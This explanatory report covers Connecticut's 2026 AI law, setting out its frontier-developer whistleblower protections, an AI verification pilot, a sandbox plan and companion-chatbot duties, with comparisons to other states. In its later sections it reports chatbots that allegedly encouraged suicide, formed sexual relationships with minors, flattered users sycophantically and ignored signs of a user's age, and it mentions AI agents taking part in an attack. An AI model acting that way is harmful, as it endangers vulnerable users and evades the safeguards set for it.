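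Since October 1, 2026, a frontier developer of any size may not adopt, enforce or sign a rule, policy or contract that allows certain punishments for whistleblowing. For all employees, the ban protects conduct that Connecticut's general whistleblower statute already covers. According to the copy published by FindLaw, this includes reporting a suspected violation of law to a state or federal agency and taking part in an agency's investigation at its request. The ban also protects covered employees who report an issue that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law.

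The section forbids policies and contracts that permit retaliation, but does not directly forbid retaliation itself. The general statute does forbid firing or disciplining an employee, but only for the conduct it covers. So if a company with a compliant staff handbook dismissed a researcher for warning her manager about a dangerous but lawful plan, neither rule would plainly apply. The attorney general could argue that the dismissal enforced an unwritten policy, and a court may well agree, since the legislature's own analysts summarized the section as a ban on "disciplining or penalizing" whistleblowers.

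The law also leaves unclear whom an employee must report to. California protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Connecticut's text specifies no recipient, and it mentions managers and such colleagues only when it bars companies from letting them retaliate. It could be read broadly to protect a warning given to anyone, perhaps even a journalist, or narrowly to protect only warnings inside the company.

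Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice posted in each workplace, give an equivalent notice to new staff and periodically send one to remote staff. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

Only large frontier developers must provide the anonymous channel, and they must have it by January 1, 2027. Covered employees must be able to use it to report information that they believe in good faith shows a danger of the kind described above. The company must then give the employee "reasonable updates" on its investigation and any action it takes. It must share the reports and updates with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

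### What the channel is for

Employees are often the only people outside management who know what an unreleased model can do. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A California State Assembly committee quoted it in an analysis of an earlier AI bill. The letter said that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only weak obligations to share what they know about the risks.

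Staff who worry about a model can already argue with their managers. A protected channel helps when a manager has a reason not to pass their concerns on, because it lets staff warn the directors.

### One report, from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at a large frontier developer is testing an unreleased model in February 2027 for its ability to help with biological weapons. The model gives her detailed, correct instructions that she cannot find anywhere else. Her managers plan to release it in a month without further safeguards.

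She is a covered employee because her job is to assess this risk. The danger fits the definition because the model is giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and an attack could easily harm more than 50 people. She needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from punishment, so she would be wise to cite her test results.

If an employee reports anonymously, the company still has to be able to send her updates, perhaps through a web page and a case number. The Act sets no timetable for these updates, whereas California requires one every month. If only three people ran the tests in question, her managers can probably guess who wrote the report even without her name, so the channel also needs a rule against retaliation.

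The company must give the report to its officers and directors at least quarterly. If she has accused the chief executive of hiding the results, the company must withhold the report from the chief executive but still give it to the others. But the model's release is only a month away, and a company that did the legal minimum could wait to show the directors the report until after the model was public.

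The Act does not then require the directors to delay the release, fix the model or tell the state. If the employee goes to a government agency herself, the general whistleblower statute protects her only for reporting a suspected violation of law, and section 2 doesn't make it unlawful to release a dangerous model. She might be able to rely on another state's law, such as California's, which requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. Connecticut's whistleblower statute covers suspected violations of "any state or federal law", but a court would have to decide whether that includes the law of another state.

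If the company demoted her for a report that the general statute protects, she could sue for her old job, back pay and lost benefits. She would first have to use any available administrative remedies, and would then have 90 days to sue. The court could also award legal costs to the winning side, but no other damages.

### The penalty

A developer that breaks section 2 owes the state at most $1,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in about that much every minute. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If each employee who received no notice counted as a separate violation, a company that failed to notify 1,000 covered employees might owe $1 million.

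Court orders are a more serious threat than the fine. The attorney general can ask the Superior Court in Hartford to make a company set up its channel or withdraw a policy, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. If the state wins, it can also recover its investigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorneys' fees, which could easily exceed the fine.

### How three other states regulate the same companies

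California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day as New York's law, but some of its main duties begin a year later.

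| | Connecticut | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | No duty | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Anonymous channel for staff | Yes, by January 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
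| Maximum fine | $1,000 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In a safety framework, a large developer describes how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects the model's weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must follow its own framework and can be fined if it does not. The three states require nearly the same contents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing New York's law closer to California's.

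California, Illinois and New York also have very similar definitions of a critical safety incident. One example is a loss of control that causes death or injury, and another is harm from a catastrophic risk. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) called the 72-hour reporting limit in Illinois and New York "considerably shorter" than California's 15 days. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the company must then alert a suitable authority such as the police. The reports go to officials and are exempt from public records laws, so residents will mostly learn of incidents from anonymized annual summaries. Large developers must also send these states regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

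Only Illinois requires an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* noted that the audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. Connecticut left outside checks of AI models to a separate pilot program.

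New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened registration on November 10, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which equals Connecticut's maximum penalty for an entire violation of its whistleblower rules.

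### Does Connecticut add anything?

Lawyers who track frontier AI laws generally leave Connecticut off the list of states with comprehensive ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both count Illinois as the third such state, although Lamont had signed Connecticut's Act about six weeks earlier. The omission is fair, because Connecticut's section has none of the duties that make the other three laws comprehensive.

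Even as a whistleblower law, Connecticut's provision is weaker than California's, from which it takes much of its wording. A California employee who sues for retaliation need only show that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can also award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. California's law also protects reports that a company has violated the law's transparency rules. Such a violation is much easier to prove than a catastrophic danger, because the employee can compare what the company published with what it did.

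Connecticut may add more relative to New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* listed whistleblower protections among the duties common to California, New York and Illinois, but New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains none. Illinois does have them, including a ban on retaliation, an anonymous channel and a notice of rights, with enforcement by the attorney general alone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The same bill amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

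Connecticut's protections may extend to staff in New York. The company must do business in Connecticut, as one with paying customers there probably does, but the Act does not require the employee to work in the state. Read literally, it would cover a researcher in Manhattan or London. A company would very likely object that Connecticut cannot regulate jobs elsewhere, and courts are often reluctant to apply a state's employment law to work done outside it.

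Connecticut's definition of a developer also includes a company that merely intends to train a model above the threshold, while the other states' definitions apply only after training has begun. An employee could therefore be protected while the company is still planning the training run, when a warning is easiest to act on.

In practice, the section probably adds little to California's law. A company that already runs the channel California requires can meet Connecticut's requirements with a few changes to its notices and policies. The section would matter most to safety staff who work in Connecticut, and to those at a developer that does business there but falls outside California's law. Few safety staff at the leading laboratories are likely to be in either group.

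## How will independent checks and test programs for AI work?

Section 33 of Public Act 26-15 set up a pilot program for outside checks of AI models, but a second law repealed it before it took effect and put a close copy in section 47. That law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), runs 153 pages and covers subjects that include cannabis and fire inspections. It began as House Bill 5222, which passed the House 145 to 5 and the Senate 35 to 1 on May 5 and 6, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The House had passed Senate Bill 5 only days earlier. Lamont signed the second law on June 2, six days after he signed Public Act 26-15.

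The pilot now runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031, rather than from July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030 as Section 33 had proposed. Summaries of Senate Bill 5 that give the 2030 end date are outdated.

### What a verifier has to propose

The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five "independent verification organizations" to check whether AI models meet standards for preventing personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms and other harms. No company has to take part. Section 47 doesn't define an AI model or set a minimum size, so a verifier could check a large general chatbot or a small program that reads X-rays.

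Under section 33, verifiers test models against best practices, and a model that passes could still break the law. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research summarized the section's aim as compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, but neither version of the text sets that aim.

The applicant chooses which risks to check. For each one it must propose:

- an acceptable level of risk
- a metric that can show whether a model stays within that level
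- a target for the metric, with the source of the data behind it
- a method for checking that verified models keep meeting the target

The application must also cover the verifier's audit methods, staff qualifications, governance and policies on conflicts of interest. Where appropriate, it must explain how the methods fit with those of bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement.

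Suppose an organization wants to check whether chatbots give dangerous advice about medicines. It proposes to accept one dangerous answer in 10,000 and to have pharmacists judge the answers to a large set of test questions. If a model's true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of getting *n* safe answers in a row would be 0.9999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. So the organization would need about 30,000 answers, all of them safe, to be 95% confident that the model meets the target. A model at the limit that answers five million such questions a month would still give about 500 dangerous answers in that time.

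Under section 33, the department would have signed a memorandum of understanding with each verifier, defining which harms the verifier covered and the minimum standards for companies. Public Act 26-100 dropped the memorandum. The application now describes the scope, and the law imposes the other conditions directly. A verifier must set minimum standards, send the department data and an annual report, and require companies to take part in a way that is transparent to the public. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis of House Bill 5222, the annual report goes to the attorney general, but the law requires verifiers to send it to the department.

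A verifier must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a "material change", such as new training data or a new intended use, and for suspending the model's verification if necessary. Companies update their models often, so a verification from March may describe a model that customers no longer use in June. The law gives examples of a material change but sets no threshold, so when a model is reassessed will depend largely on how strictly each verifier defines the term.

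The commissioner of consumer protection may suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if the verifier's process is ineffective or misleading, if it breaks the law's conditions, if it is not independent, or if its participation is no longer in the public interest. The commissioner may also do so when a verified model causes the kind of harm the program is meant to prevent, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

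The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, with the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut. The institute then reports to the legislature by January 31, 2029. Public Act 26-100 delayed the pilot's start by three months but kept these deadlines, so the department has 15 months to approve verifiers, let them check some models and judge the results. It will probably have few finished verifications to study and no lawsuits in which a company has used one.

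### What a company gains by passing

A company whose AI model passes verification may use that as evidence in court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage that the model caused, and only for harms within the scope the state approved. The company cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency.

Suppose a verifier that checks medical advice has passed a chatbot. A man in New Haven asks the chatbot how much of a painkiller he can take, follows its wrong answer and damages his liver. He sues the company for negligence. The company may show the jury its verification, because he claims a personal injury and the verification covers wrong doses. The jury can give this some weight, but the law does not require it to presume that the company was careful. His lawyers might reply that the test questions left out people who drink heavily, as he does.

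The evidence rule covers only injury and property damage, so if the chatbot had also leaked his medical history, the verification would not help against a claim about the leak alone, even if the verifier had checked the model's privacy safeguards. If the attorney general sued over misleading advertisements for the chatbot, the court could not admit the verification.

The company would also lose the benefit in the man's suit if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier on something material or failed to make a correction the verifier required. This exception is clumsily worded. Under it, the evidence rule "shall not apply" to such a company, which, read literally, would also lift the ban on using a verification against the state and leave a reckless company better off than a careful one. According to the Connecticut General Assembly analysis, the exception makes the evidence inadmissible,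 and a court would very likely agree.

The verifier would probably keep its approval after one such injury, because the state accepted a risk level that allows for a few. But if the commissioner found that the test had ignored heavy drinkers, the omission might well count as a material deficiency.

For most companies this benefit looks small. Courts often let defendants in negligence cases show that they followed accepted safety standards, so a company might have been able to use a verification even without a statute. Out-of-state companies also often move such suits to federal courts, which mostly apply their own rules of evidence. The safe harbor that the Senate deleted in April would have offered much broader protection, even against the state.

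### Where the idea came from

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They wanted governments to license private regulators, both for-profit and nonprofit, that would compete to sell their services to the companies they oversee. Competition would draw money and talent into finding better ways to regulate.

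Private regulators could compete by being lenient. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark proposed that the government set the outcomes and license only regulators that achieve them, an idea they developed further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In banking, for example, the government might set a minimum level of consumer access to credit and let the private regulators decide how to reach it.

Connecticut's pilot departs from this on the most important point, which is who sets the acceptable level of risk. Under section 47, the applicant proposes the level, and the department decides whether to approve the application. Hadfield nevertheless praised the pilot as a system in which "government sets the safety outcomes", in a press release from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification. The law gives no test for the department's decision, so the department could approve two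 verifiers for the same risk at different levels, and companies could choose the less strict one. The department could also refuse to approve different levels, but it has to run the pilot "within available appropriations" and has already said that it lacks money for new duties.

The pilot is also voluntary. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of a regulatory market, assumed a government strong enough to make every AI company work with at least one private regulator. A voluntary program needs to reward companies for joining. Connecticut offers only the evidence rule, while *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, proposed protecting companies that join from liability when customers misuse their models.

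Two other states took up the idea in 2026. Virginia told its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study independent verification. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813, which Fathom sponsored, sets up a voluntary system like Connecticut's, and the state must certify verifiers by January 1, 2028. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing certain audits. Newsom's office called the two laws the first of their kind in the nation, although Connecticut had enacted its pilot three months earlier.

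### The case for the pilot, and three doubts

Maroney defends the pilot by arguing that AI changes faster than legislatures can regulate it. A verifier can rewrite its tests in a few weeks, while a change to a statute usually must wait for the next legislative session. Compared with a company's own reviews, outside checks could also reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

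Whether verifiers reduce conflicts of interest depends partly on who pays them. Section 47 requires a policy on conflicts but does not stop verifiers from charging the companies they check, and they will probably have to, since the state provides no money for them. A verifier that fails too many models may lose customers. A recent inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how hard it is to avoid depending on AI companies. METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's AI agents took part. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free and relied on a model from the same family as the one in the attack. This shows that a serious inquiry can cost more than many nonprofits could easily afford, though it does not show that METR's findings were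 biased.

Fathom replies that similar arrangements work in financial auditing and product safety certification. Companies do pay their own financial auditors, and the system mostly works, but those auditors follow detailed common standards and face lawsuits and regulators when they fail. Even so, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts for years. Connecticut's main safeguard is the commissioner's power to revoke a verifier's approval, which will deter weak testing only if the department has staff who can recognize it.

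Some also doubt that anyone can measure these risks well enough yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology called it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want, and said there was little agreement on the key risks. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, made the related complaint that the state's mandatory audit law "describes a profession that does not exist". The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's bills because national and international standards were still developing and a separate state system could add to the confusion.

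The best defense of Connecticut's program is that it is a pilot, and a profession has to start somewhere. Some narrow risks, such as a model giving wrong doses for common medicines, are already fairly easy to test for. It is much harder to test whether a model would help with a cyberattack in a way no tester anticipated. An honest verifier would start with the easier risks, but a company might then advertise its model as "verified" when the check covered only a small part of what could go wrong. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reported that companies would be able to earn seals of approval. Section 47 mentions no seal and has no rule on how companies may advertise their verification, although CUTPA would still forbid a deceptive claim.

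The pilot may also attract few companies. However, Fathom called the evidence rule "a meaningful market incentive", and customers such as hospitals and schools might prefer verified products. OpenAI supported both of California's bills, so at least one large developer sees some value in the approach. But supporting a bill is a much smaller commitment than handing a model to an outside tester. No company can join Connecticut's pilot before October 2027, so there is no direct evidence of demand.

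Legislators could raise demand by offering more legal protection, but that would make the measurement problem more serious. If verification could block a suit by the attorney general, a poor test could block a justified one. Because the tests are immature, the weak incentive is probably right for a pilot, even if only a handful of companies join.

### The sandbox is still only a plan

Section 3 of the Act, which Public Act 26-100 left in place, orders only a plan for a regulatory sandbox, although some reports said that Senate Bill 5 created one. From July 1, 2027, the commissioner of economic and community development must work on the plan with the officials in charge of banking, insurance, public health and administrative services. Recommendations for legislation are due by January 1, 2028. The legislature would then have to pass another law before the sandbox could open.

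The sandbox would let an applicant test a new product or service temporarily, on a limited scale, under looser licensing and other legal requirements. For instance, a company whose AI gives medical advice might be excused from some state licensing rules for a trial with a few hundred patients. The state could not waive federal law, which also covers many medical and financial products.

Utah has the best-known program of this kind. A 2024 law set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with a "learning laboratory", a name that Connecticut's February draft also used. The office can ease state rules for a company for up to a year, with one possible extension, while it studies the product. One of its first agreements was with ElizaChat, a company building a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In 2025 Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots that drew on the office's work. Texas also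 has a sandbox, created by a law in force since January 2026, that allows tests of up to three years.

Utah has used its program partly to learn what to regulate. Connecticut's stated purpose is "establishing a competitive business environment", and section 3 does not require the commissioner to plan how the state would learn from the tests. But the commissioner must contact other states' programs about a shared one. A shared program could help a small state, because a company might submit one application to reach customers in several states but not to reach Connecticut's alone. Each state would still have to waive its own laws, and licensing rules for doctors, lenders and insurers differ considerably between states.

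## What must companion chatbots do, and not do?

Sections 4 to 6 of the Act regulate AI companions, which are chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user. Unlike the verification pilot, these rules are mandatory, and they apply to companies of any size. They take effect on January 1, 2027. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) incorrectly gives the date as October 1, 2026.

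### Which chatbots count

A companion is any AI that people can talk to in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This last requirement depends on what the product can do, so a chatbot can qualify even if nobody advertises it as a friend.

The Act then lists seven exceptions:

- chatbots used only for business purposes such as customer service, internal research, patient care, education or financial services, if nobody markets them to consumers as companions
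- video game chatbots that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to make users emotionally attached
- school tools designed solely for particular curriculum goals, without open-ended companionship
- health care tools, such as medication reminders, that do not pose as human, have no human-like features and are not meant to meet emotional needs
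- narrow tools for one topic or task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health
- companies that supply a model to someone else, to the extent that they do not alone decide how users will encounter it

A product can lose most of these exceptions through an update. For example, a game character that starts helping players with their homework loses its exception because it no longer talks only about the game. Under the last exception, a start-up that builds a virtual girlfriend on a model it rents from OpenAI is the operator, and OpenAI probably is not.

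The consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably count as companions too, although the Act never names them. They write like people and can remember earlier conversations. None of the exceptions fits well, because people use these apps for almost anything and each maker controls its own app. In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ChatGPT told a teenage account, "whenever you drop by here, bring the weird questions". The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) said such language presents the relationship as ongoing and personal, not as a series of separate answers.

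A company could argue that remembering someone's coding project is not a relationship. The legislature also deliberately dropped a definition that would have covered most chatbots. DLA Piper (2026) called Connecticut's definition broad, but it was quoting that earlier wording. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) found the final scope similar to that of laws in California, Georgia, New York, Oregon and Washington. The Idaho and Iowa laws are broader in scope because they do not require a sustained relationship.

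The rules protect anyone who uses a companion chatbot "for personal use within the state". Unlike the subscription rules, they cover a tourist in Connecticut but not a Connecticut resident vacationing in Florida, so a company needs to know where its users are rather than where they live.

### What operators owe every user

Each companion must have a protocol that uses "evidence-based methods" to detect when a user's words clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. The protocol must also include measures to stop the companion from encouraging any of these. When the companion detects a risk, it must refer the user to suitable mental health resources, including 988, the national crisis line. If the user expresses such a risk again, the companion must refer them to mental health services in a way that follows clinical best practices. Giving the same phone number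 twice would probably not be enough, but the Act does not describe an adequate second referral. The operator must publish the protocol prominently on its website.

Knapton (2026), in *New AI safeguards move forward as Connecticut Senate approves child protection bill*, told viewers that companies would have to make "reasonable efforts" to detect such risks. That phrase comes from the committee's version. The Act requires more, since a company needs some evidence that its method works. But the duty to refer a user begins only once the companion has detected a risk, so a company with a poor detector would have to make fewer referrals. The duty's effect therefore depends largely on how strictly the attorney general and the courts read "evidence-based".

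The Act does not require a company to have a person read the conversation, call the police or tell a parent.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. If a reasonable user would think the companion was a person, the operator must provide a notice that it is AI. The notice can be a written label that stays visible throughout. Otherwise the operator must give a notice at the start of the first conversation in any 24-hour period, then at least every hour for users under 18 and every three hours for adults.

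IBTimes UK overstated the rule when it reported that every provider would have to give hourly notices, whatever the user's age. Most people know that ChatGPT is a computer program, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to give them timed notices. The rule is a much better fit for apps whose characters have human names and photographs.

### Extra rules for users under 18

Section 6 applies when an operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. The operator must then have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to stop the companion from:

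- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating, or illegal drinking or drug use
- offering mental health services, unless it meets special conditions
- discouraging the user from seeing a licensed mental health professional or asking a suitable adult for help
- having any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction with the user
- using manipulative techniques to keep the user talking
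- optimizing engagement in a way that disregards the other bans

The Act lists eight manipulative techniques. A companion may not prompt a young user to come to it for emotional support, praise the user excessively, build a romantic bond, or act hurt or lonely when the user wants to leave. It also may not try to isolate the user from family and friends, encourage the user to keep things from a parent, discourage breaks, or say that the user must buy something to keep the relationship going.

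Each technique counts only if it is "intended to extend interaction". A court would probably look at what the companion's makers intended, so the attorney general might need internal documents about how they trained it. The separate ban on romantic interaction does not require this intent.

A companion may offer mental health services to minors only if its makers designed it for that purpose, follow clinical best practices and have clear lines of accountability for harm. Users and their therapists must have easy access to information about its functions, limits and privacy policies. The companion must state at the start of each conversation that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody may market it as a substitute for one.

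Operators must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. The Act sets no limit on how long a minor may talk to a companion chatbot.

According to IBTimes UK, DLA Piper thought the law might in practice ban general chatbots for Connecticut residents under 18, because developers cannot reliably make language models avoid the listed behavior. The final text is less strict and requires safeguards as good as the industry's, so one bad reply does not prove a violation. The article also listed bans on putting validation above accuracy and on using variable rewards. Neither is in the Act, so the analysis probably relied on an earlier version.

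The reference to industry standards is also a problem because companies largely set those standards themselves. If most operators have weak safeguards, a weak safeguard may satisfy the law.

### How an operator learns a user's age

The Act does not require companies to check identity documents. An operator has reason to believe a user is a minor if the user registered as one, and probably also if the user mentions being in eighth grade. But section 6 protects an operator that, before providing the companion, knew or had reason to believe the user was an adult. These rules conflict when a 13-year-old signs up as a 19-year-old.

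The Youth AI Safety Institute tested almost exactly this case. It set up several ChatGPT accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission. OpenAI says it can estimate age from signals like these. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never switched on its teen protections.

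If this happened in Connecticut after January 1, OpenAI could cite the age on the account. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI provides the companion anew in every chat, and that its product had already written that the user was 13. The attorney general's reading fits the section's purpose better, but the word "before" gives the company a real argument.

### A 15-year-old's three-hour conversation

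A 15-year-old in Waterbury who registered with her real age opens a companion app at 7 p.m. one day in February 2027. The app's character, Leo, has a photograph and texts like a boy in her class, so a reasonable user might take it for a person. Because the app has no permanent label, it must tell her at 7:00 that she is talking to AI, then remind her by 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00 if she is still using the app.

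At 7:30 she asks whether Leo is real. The operator must have taken reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from saying yes. At 8:10 she asks Leo to be her boyfriend. The app's safeguards should make the chatbot decline, but it can stay friendly and ask about her day.

At 8:40 she writes that she has stopped eating lunch to lose weight. The safeguards should stop Leo from encouraging her. But the app probably does not have to refer her to anyone, because the referral duty covers only suicide, self-harm and violence, and the Act defines self-harm as intentional self-injury.

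At 9:10 she writes that she wants to die. The app should detect this and give her the 988 number and other resources. At 9:25 she writes it again, and the app must now refer her to mental health services in line with clinical best practices. She asks Leo not to tell her mother. Leo must not keep her talking by encouraging her to keep the secret, but the operator does not have to tell her mother.

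At 9:55 she says good night, and Leo is not allowed to reply that it will be lonely without her. Her parents could have used the operator's tools to end the session earlier, but only if they knew about the app.

The Act counts "continuous artificial intelligence companion interaction", which probably means time with the companion rather than time in one chat window. An operator might still claim that a user who opened a new chat every 20 minutes never had an hour-long conversation. ChatGPT's break reminders appeared to time each chat separately when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested them. Its testers saw no reminders in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts split across several chats.

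### Lawsuits over deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with a character on the app Character.AI, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). A wrongful death suit that year alleged that the company's chatbots had exploited a child emotionally and sexually and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigating the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Early in 2026, Character.AI settled several suits over self-harm and suicide, so no jury decided whether its chatbots caused the harm.

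OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Families suing in San Francisco don't yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

These cases can show what a chatbot wrote to someone in danger. They are weaker evidence of how often chatbots cause deaths, because people already in crisis may turn to a chatbot, and lawyers choose the worst conversations. The Act's basic rules do not depend on how often such deaths occur, because referring someone to a crisis line takes little effort, and a chatbot should not encourage suicide even if doing so rarely changes what anyone does.

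### The states' cases, and Connecticut's part

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Connecticut was not among them. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Florida had sued in June, and all eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

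The suits allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, gave dangerous medical advice and preyed on teenagers, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the incidents may have happened before August, when OpenAI launched a version for teenagers.

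Separately, a coalition of attorneys general began investigating OpenAI in June. In its subpoena, the coalition asked about minors, user engagement and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). It is unclear whether Connecticut belongs to the coalition.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and planned to sell its platform together with its users' chats. Connecticut Attorney General Tong and colleagues from more than 40 other jurisdictions objected. They said the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, and put no conditions on what the buyer could do with the data. According to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney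 General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, the states also argued that the service already appeared to break general consumer law and would commit further violations once new chatbot rules start in Connecticut and elsewhere on January 1, 2027.

The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million. The Character.AI team announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the sale would exclude all accounts and data of users under 18. This meets one of the states' main demands, although the company can exclude only the accounts of minors it can identify. A court hearing is due on December 7 and 8, and the company expects the sale to close around December 31. The new owner would then have to comply with sections 4 to 6 almost immediately.

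### How many teenagers use these chatbots

Maroney told WSHU that 70% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot in the last month. The closest figure is from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which found that 72% had used one at least once. Just over half used them a few times a month or more, so he overstated regular use.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a newer survey that covers AI more broadly, polled 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these children, 67% had used a chatbot, rising to 77% among those aged 16 and 17. Of those who used any AI, 37% (about 32% of all the children surveyed) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of the children who had discussed these things with AI said they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

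The Pew Research Center's figure is lower, with 12% of teenagers using chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). The two surveys asked different questions, so a child who once complained to ChatGPT about a friend might count in the first but not in Pew's.

Common Sense Media also found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Lonely children may seek out AI, as the report acknowledged, so this does not show that AI makes them lonely. Among children who had seen a chatbot say or show something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, only a third told a trusted adult. This finding is more useful for judging the Act, because rules that rely on parents to notice a problem would miss most cases.

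### Testing a chatbot on users at risk

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its teen version on August 18, 2026. The institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

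| Share of ChatGPT's replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any resource, all 201 prompts | 77% | 74% |
| Named a crisis hotline, all 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
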